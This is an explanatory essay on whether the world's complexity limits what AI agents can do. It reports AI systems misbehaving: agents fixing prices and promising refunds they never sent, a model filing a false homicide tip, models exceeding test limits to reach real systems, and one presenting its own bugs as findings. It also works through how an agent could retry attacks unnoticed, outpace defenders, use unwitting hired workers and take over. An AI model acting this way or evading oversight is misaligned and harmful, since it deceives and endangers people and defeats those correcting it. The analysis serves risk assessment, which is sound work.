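When METR divided its tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, agents had improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness would delay agents rather than stop them. If messiness cut the length of tasks agents can complete to a tenth, and that length doubled every 3.6 months, agents would need about a year to catch up. But the messier half still consisted of fairly tidy software tasks, so METR could not tell whether agents would improve at a similar rate on tasks like negotiating or setting a company's strategy.

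Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have seen the same acceleration. METR added tasks requiring judgment to its 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

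Companies' records of their own work provide another check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), are less impressive. Agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

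Ramez Naam, whose doubts about computing power Branwen was answering, thinks such records discredit the famous charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success, a stricter standard than METR usually uses. It reports that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for matching models. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times the internal figure of about 12 minutes.

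If the gap were a constant factor of 33, agents would close it in about 18 months at METR's pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. This is the best evidence that messiness does more than delay agents, though four months is a short time to establish a trend. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability.

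Naam discusses another objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15 percent of them, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon would then look very short even if it were quite reliable.

### Mistakes that add up and mistakes that agents fix

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same risk of ruining its task in every hour of work, and completes half of all 27-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

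(1/2)^(t/27).

For this chance to be 99 percent, *t* must be 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes, so an employer who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred could not give the agent longer tasks. The agent would complete a task of 2,000 hours, about a year's work, once in 2 × 10²² attempts. This calculation applies Barak and Edelman's formula for the fading training signal to an agent that has finished training.

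The formula assumes that a mistake ruins the task permanently, but agents can often find and fix mistakes, and small improvements in error correction can greatly lengthen the horizon. In this example, the risk of a mistake is about 2.5 percent an hour. If a second agent reviewed each hour's work and corrected 90 percent of mistakes, the risk of an uncorrected mistake would fall to 0.25 percent an hour and the horizon would rise to about 270 hours. If it corrected 99 percent, the horizon would be about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year's work.

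Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending money to a fraudster or a confidential email to a journalist. If one in 20 mistakes is irreversible, even a perfect reviewer who checks the work afterwards cannot raise the horizon above 540 hours, or about three months of work. A reviewer who checks each action before the agent takes it could raise the horizon further, but would slow the agent down.

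OpenAI's figures are a poor fit for the assumption that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute of a task. Under that assumption, an agent with an 80 percent chance of completing a 12-minute task would complete a three-hour task only 3.5 percent of the time, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks around that length. One possible reason is that agents recover from mistakes. Another is that an agent fails at some tasks however short they are and completes most of the others reliably.

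For tasks longer than anyone has tested, the predicted success rate depends heavily on the choice of curve. For a 270-hour task, ten times the horizon, the constant-risk formula gives a success rate of 0.1 percent, while METR's curve with *b* equal to 1 gives 9 percent. Both figures are extrapolations, and an argument that agents must fail at long plans because errors compound depends on which one is closer to the truth.

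### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests how well agents handle unfamiliar tasks, which is a separate difficulty from length or messiness. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan a solution. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

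When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

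MindStudio explains that the adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The extra 30 points therefore probably come from better memory of what the model has already worked out, rather than better reasoning at each step. This fits the theorem by Yamin and colleagues, in which an agent that does not know which environment it is in has to remember what it has learned. Products such as ChatGPT may also keep this reasoning, which would make the adapted setup closer to ordinary use. Its scores are still not comparable with those of models tested without it.

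These scores, the day-long software tasks and SIMA 2's results in unfamiliar video games all weaken the strong version of the argument from complexity. But these games also have fixed rules, and ARC Prize has cautioned, according to MindStudio, that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

### Work an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The staff graded each result against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

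The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to how useful a model is in a particular office.

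Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who made this mistake might also miss it, but an experienced researcher would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

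Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits weaken the argument that error correction will let agents complete long tasks, because a reviewer that prefers the worse version will not correct it. Using a different model as the reviewer might help, but only if it does not have the same preferences.

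No model met the standard on any task, but this result makes the models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, the test will only ever contain tasks that models fail. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

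### Running a shop

Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive would have to make good decisions for years. The closest trials involve much smaller businesses. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. None of these decisions is hard, but the agent has to keep making them for simulated months.

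The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But it was unreliable, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, the agent decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Andon Labs later made a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go bankrupt. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Some of its methods were dishonest. It told a customer it would send a refund but did not, and in a version with several competing machines, it arranged for its rivals to fix prices.

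Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop in its San Francisco office. In spring 2025 the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. By the end of the year, newer models and better tools had mostly eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive to supervise the agent, but this helped less than requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

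Wall Street Journal reporters had a similar machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console. One of them used a forged document to persuade the AI chief executive that the board had restricted its powers. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Unpredictable demand for snacks did these agents little harm. Their worst losses came from customers who lied to them or pressed them for favours. This supports the idea that opponents are a greater obstacle than chaos. However, training can make a model less gullible, and these shopkeepers were much weaker than current models. More recently, according to Mowshowitz, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other challenges. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual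 tasks done on a computer. His judgement excludes dealing with other people, which is much of a chief executive's job.

None of these trials tests Barak and Edelman's prediction. To test it, researchers would have to make a company run by an AI compete with one run by a person with equally good AI advisers, for long enough that differences in strategy matter.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

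The vending-machine agent that wrote to the FBI was not pursuing a hidden goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models will fail like this, in ways that serve no purpose, or by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They use the same division of error into bias and variance that explains the success of simple rules, but measure both over many attempts by one trained model at the same task. Bias is then the error that all the attempts share. They define error-incoherence as

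variance / (bias² + variance).

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a delivery will take ten days. One model's estimates average 12 days, with a standard deviation of one day. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence, the share of its mean squared error that comes from variance, is 1/5, or 20 percent. A better model's estimates average 10.5 days, with the same standard deviation. Its squared bias is 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. The better model has a higher error-incoherence because it has less bias, even though its estimates vary no more than the other model's.

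Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They measured error on the multiple-choice questions from the probabilities the model gave each answer, and for repairs they recorded which tests the new code passed.

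The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

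The results for larger models were mixed. Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by moving downhill. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

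Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey measured people's opinions, so it is weak evidence about how future AI systems will behave.

Critics on LessWrong objected that the paper overemphasized the cases where larger models were less consistent. Error-incoherence is also easy to misread, because it can rise when a model becomes more accurate without becoming more erratic, as in the delivery example. The tested models are also old and fairly small by the standards of late 2026.

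A more serious limitation is that the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything else. But an agent might be misaligned because its training rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge that systematic error could then come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how common misaligned goals will be, and more about how reliably today's models carry out the goals they have.

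### Does inconsistency protect anyone?

An agent that loses track of its plan is less likely to complete a takeover that takes years. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But accidents can kill people even when no plan is behind them, for example if a random error occurs in the control system of a chemical plant.

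The software repairs show another problem with relying on inconsistency. Suppose an agent's code passes a certain test with probability *r*. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − *r*, the squared bias is (1 − *r*)² and the variance is *r*(1 − *r*). For that test, error-incoherence is therefore

r(1 − r) / (1 − r) = r.

An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Its inconsistency protects people if the first failure exposes the agent or uses up its only chance. Inconsistency gives much less protection if the agent can quietly try again, for example when guessing which employee will approve a false invoice.

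Agents can also reduce inconsistency by combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of *E*, which divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't reset the world after each attempt. But it could draw up ten plans and compare them before carrying one out. This would remove some of the random errors in planning, but not errors it makes while acting.

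### From days of work to years of planning

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and to a decade's work in under three years. METR does not think current models are close to this on real projects. In June, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about what to measure and which information to put first.

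Even a METR time horizon of ten years would not refute the weak version of the argument from complexity. METR measures the length of a task in hours of human labour, whereas Barak and Edelman's long-term goals are ones where it takes years to learn whether the strategy is working. A team of programmers might need 20,000 hours to write an operating system, but they can test each part on the day they finish it. A chief executive can decide in an afternoon to enter a new market and wait five years to learn whether it was a mistake. An AI agent's success at tasks like writing the operating system is not much evidence that it would be good at decisions like the chief executive's.

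The weak version also concerns an agent's advantage over people who have their own AI tools, which none of this research measures. The models that let an agent complete longer tasks are also available to its opponents, unless the most capable models are the misaligned ones. If Naam is right that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks, people may also have more time to prepare.

A misaligned agent could divide a plan of several years into tasks that each take a day or two and have a clear result, such as opening an account, writing a program or hiring a contractor. Current agents can do many tasks of this size. They are much worse at deciding which tasks to attempt, noticing that the plan has stopped working and choosing a better one. An agent trying to keep control of a company or a country would need to do all three for years.

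## How much competence harmful action needs

An agent that only wanted to ruin the company might not need to do any of those things, because the competence an agent needs depends on the harm it does. It could send the money abroad and delete the accounts, and an audit the following year would come too late to prevent the damage.

Local damage affects one person, organization or place. Widespread damage, such as a power cut across half a country, affects many at once. In a lasting seizure of control, an agent gains power over something like a government or an economy, and people cannot take it back.

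| Level of harm | What the agent must know | How long it must stay on course | Must it outwit people who respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage | How a few steps work in one place | Minutes to days | Rarely, if it finishes before anyone notices |
| Widespread damage | A weakness that many systems share, or something that spreads by itself | Hours to weeks, sometimes after long preparation | Only if people can repair the damage as fast as it spreads |
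| Lasting seizure of control | How to gain and keep power, and how people will react | Years | Yes, again and again |

Premise 1 of the argument from complexity is that catastrophic harm requires steering large systems over long periods. A lasting seizure of control requires this by definition. But damage that kills millions of people is also a catastrophe, so whether the premise is true depends on how much steering such damage takes.

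### When breaking is easier than steering

A working system needs many things to be right at the same time, and an attacker has to spoil only one of them. Suppose a company has 200 computers, and each has a 99 percent chance of being secure, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are secure is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

An intruder who can find any weak computer gets in 87 percent of the time, even though the staff have properly secured nearly every machine.

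Breaking something also takes less foresight than controlling it. A pinball player can't choose the ball's path between the bumpers because its motion is chaotic, but can lose the ball simply by not using the flippers.

Lasting damage is harder to cause when people repair what breaks. In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a 2015 attack on computers that controlled part of Ukraine's power grid. Hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off electricity to about 200,000 people, but utility workers bypassed the computers and restored power within a few hours. Keeping the power off for a month would have required a kind of steering, because the hackers would have had to foresee and defeat one repair after another.

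Attacks on some targets also have to do a particular kind of damage. Lee mentions the computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. It came to light in 2010, and many people attribute it to the American or Israeli government. Its designers had to know the plant's equipment in detail, and the worm didn't harm most of the other computers it reached.

Damage that spreads by itself needs far less guidance. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without a plan or a world model. An agent would need a great deal of competence to make a similar virus, because that takes scientific skill, a laboratory, and people or robots to do the work, but it would need no more once it had released the virus.

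### Two simple programs

Computer programs much simpler than today's AI have also caused widespread damage. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. It got in by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords, and it didn't delete anything.

The worm checked whether each computer it reached already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. This precaution backfired because a computer that received 70 visits would acquire about ten extra copies, and machines all over the country slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, though that figure began as a guess.

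Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and most sites had recovered within a few days. A friend of Morris had posted instructions for stopping it on the first night, but they took more than a day to get through because the worm had disrupted the network.

On the afternoon of the flash crash, 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the American stock market. US regulators reported that the program's main rule was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly back and forth. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster while the price was falling.

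Within minutes the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 percent. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and about 15 minutes later most shares were back near their earlier values. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, including some at a cent a share. Critics doubt that one program caused so much of the crash, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London who had been placing orders he meant to cancel.

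Neither program contained any information about society or had to predict what would happen after the first few steps. One did widespread damage because thousands of computers shared the same flaws, the other because many trading programs reacted to the same signals. This is good evidence that widespread damage does not require an accurate world model.

People contained both programs, but this is weaker evidence of safety because the worm could not rewrite itself when programmers found a cure, and the selling program could not look for a way around the pause. An AI agent might do both. The damage was also easy to undo, which is not always the case. In 2017 a worm called NotPetya destroyed data at the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The staff did this in ten days, but only because one copy of a vital network directory survived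 in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

AI agents have already caused small, local harms that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

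The sensitive form was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. On 18 July the model wrote to the police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

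The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

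This agent needed almost no competence to make a false report. It had no plan to mislead anyone and did not know whether the tip would reach a detective. It also did very little damage. An agent that wanted to misdirect a murder investigation would have had to write a more convincing tip.

Anthropic considers these events much less severe than the four incidents described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

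In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The model exceeded the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

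People who use AI to attack computers have not needed new methods either. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Nobody had observed a large rise in attacks at that time. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is enough to do harm where organizations have neglected basic precautions.

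### A network with nobody watching

A stronger test of what AI agents can do alone is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no weak path for the model to find, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

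| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its simulated networks before. It had reported only in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

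Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to make the public versions refuse such work. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the models a head start. The result therefore shows that a complicated, carefully built network is not enough to stop these models when nobody responds, but the test did not measure how they would fare against a security team.

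Speed would help AI agents against a team of defenders. Suppose the team had a 5 percent chance, an invented figure, of noticing the intruder in each hour. An attack that took 42.6 hours would escape notice 11 percent of the time, and one that took 15.4 hours would escape notice 45 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an attack that fast would escape notice 76 percent of the time. An agent that tried to hide would probably have to work more slowly. But the calculation suggests that a faster agent could leave defenders less time to notice it, even if it understood the network no better.

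Real software can still be too difficult for AI models. The security company Irregular tests models on real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none in the highest category, "Elite".

### Trying again and again

An agent that usually fails can still do harm if it gets enough chances. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into any one company. In 3,000 independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability

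1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that each try also carries a 1 percent chance that somebody catches the agent and stops it for good. Being stopped is then ten times as likely as succeeding on any given try, so however long the agent continues, its overall chance of success is only

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

On average it gets about 90 tries before it either succeeds or has to stop.

If making the break-ins harder halves the chance of success on each try, an agent that nobody is looking for can make up for it with 6,000 tries instead of 3,000. If the agent risks detection, more tries will not help, and its overall chance of success falls from about 9 percent to about 5 percent. Complexity lowers the chance of success on each try, but this protects people only if something else, such as detection, limits the number of tries.

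But the response to a detection has to be quick and complete. If the agent gets another 500 tries before people act on a detection, its chance of success rises from 9 percent to about 45 percent. Anthropic took months to find the January incident, which would be long enough for a great many tries. Catching one copy of an agent also has to lead to stopping the others. If people must find each of ten copies separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61 percent.

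The 95 percent figure also assumes that the tries are independent. If the agent has only one method, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that it works anywhere, all 3,000 tries will almost certainly fail.

An agent that attempts local damage is more likely to get another try after failing, because a failed attempt may look like ordinary internet traffic or a mistyped password. An attempt to take over a government is much harder to overlook. If half of all such attempts ended with the agent being exposed and permanently shut down, an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of ever succeeding, even if it kept trying until it was shut down.

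### What a takeover would require

People who worry about AI takeover generally assume a capable agent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent "with reasonable accuracy" what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

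Carlsmith therefore accepts a modest version of premise 2. To take power, an agent needs a world model, but the model only has to be reasonably accurate about power. It could be very bad at predicting the weather or what a particular voter will eat.

Carlsmith also explains why such an agent would be more dangerous than a faulty machine. A nuclear meltdown causes terrible damage, but the contamination does not try to spread or to stop people from cleaning it up. An agent seeking power would try to defeat the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith is concerned with the combined effect of many systems, so the agent would not have to act alone. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent.

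*My AGI Threat Model*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the agent in more detail. It has a learned world model, a value function that scores the ideas in that model, and a planner that looks for ways to bring about the ideas that score highly. If the agent values a better microscope and works out that it needs a smaller laser first, it comes to value the laser too. It may come to value money, computing power and staying switched on in the same way, because they help with most goals.

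Byrnes expects training to produce unintended goals because several different goals can fit the same rewards. If trainers penalize an agent whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. The difference might not matter until years later, when the agent gets a chance to deceive people undetected.

This agent keeps learning after its release, so it can cope with some of the world's complexity without an accurate model of everything at the start. But it has to keep noticing its mistakes and fixing its plans for years. Current agents do this badly, even though their time horizons on tidy tasks are growing fast.

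*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that an AI can be dangerous without having goals of its own. In its story, a language model with no memory or goals only answers questions. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and then asks for a better way. The model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run the code. If the user ran this program, the model's separate answers could together act as an agent, even though nobody had trained the model to be one.

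On this view, any powerful search for effective plans is dangerous, because the most effective plan is often to act through an agent. If so, disaster requires no hidden motive, but it still requires competence. According to the essay, the program might simply crash. Disaster would require thousands of pieces of code to find and correct one another's errors, and the evidence from current agents is weakest on this point. But the first step is no longer hypothetical, since developers now routinely let models write and run their own code.

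### The need for human help

Lee accepts that AI may become more intelligent than people but doubts that it could take over soon. Controlling the world takes factories, power stations and workers, and an AI would start with none of them. Hoel made a similar point about resources. Lee's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. Szilard could not build one himself, because it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the finished bombs.

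An AI would also need people to keep it running. If it killed everyone with a virus, nobody would repair the power lines, replace broken servers or mend the robots. Lee concludes that a takeover would need robots that can do most physical work, and that this would take decades. He would rather protect the physical world, for example by keeping the computers that run power plants on separate networks, than try to prevent harmful AI from ever existing.

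This is a serious obstacle to seizing control, but it gives much less protection against damage. An agent that didn't care about its own survival, or hadn't thought about who repairs the servers, could still do something that led to its own destruction. Lee argues that even if hacks of physical infrastructure became 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's existence. He counted three important hacks in about 15 years, so 100 times that rate would be 20 a year. An attack 10 times as damaging as the one on Ukraine's power grid would leave two million people without power, which many people would call a disaster even though humanity would survive it.

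Lee also thinks an AI would struggle to find loyal conspirators, because it has no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. That may be true, but an AI could also use ordinary workers who don't know its plan. The shipping company's AI could hire one contractor to install servers, another to register a business and a third to move equipment, and none of them would need to know what the others were doing. Secrecy would become harder as the project grew, because each new worker might ask what the servers are for.

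### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might also give up control gradually, without any AI planning to take it. Governments and companies take some account of what people want because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, they have less reason to do so.

A shipping company might let AI handle invoices, then contracts, then routes and hiring, because each step saves money. After ten years, the board approves whatever the AI proposes because nobody left at the company knows enough to object. If the same thing happens in banks, newspapers and ministries, people could lose most of their influence over events even though no AI system planned for this to happen.

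No agent would need an accurate model of society for this to happen, so complexity would not prevent it. Complexity might even make it worse, because when a thousand organizations have delegated decisions to AI, it is hard to tell which decisions are causing an unwanted change, or whether AI is causing it at all.

The usual reply is that institutions can stop or reverse the process. Lee thinks it would be gradual enough to give people plenty of time to change course. Recent events give this some support. Anthropic removed live internet access from its internal evaluations after finding the false police tip and similar actions, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

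Those decisions were fairly easy, because no hospital or port depended on the tests. The shipping company could take invoicing back from the AI in a week while it still employed accountants. Ten years later, it would have to find and train new ones, and might lose customers to rivals that had kept their AI. Time to change course is useful only if people can still do the work themselves. Ukraine's utility workers restored power within hours because they could still operate the grid by hand.
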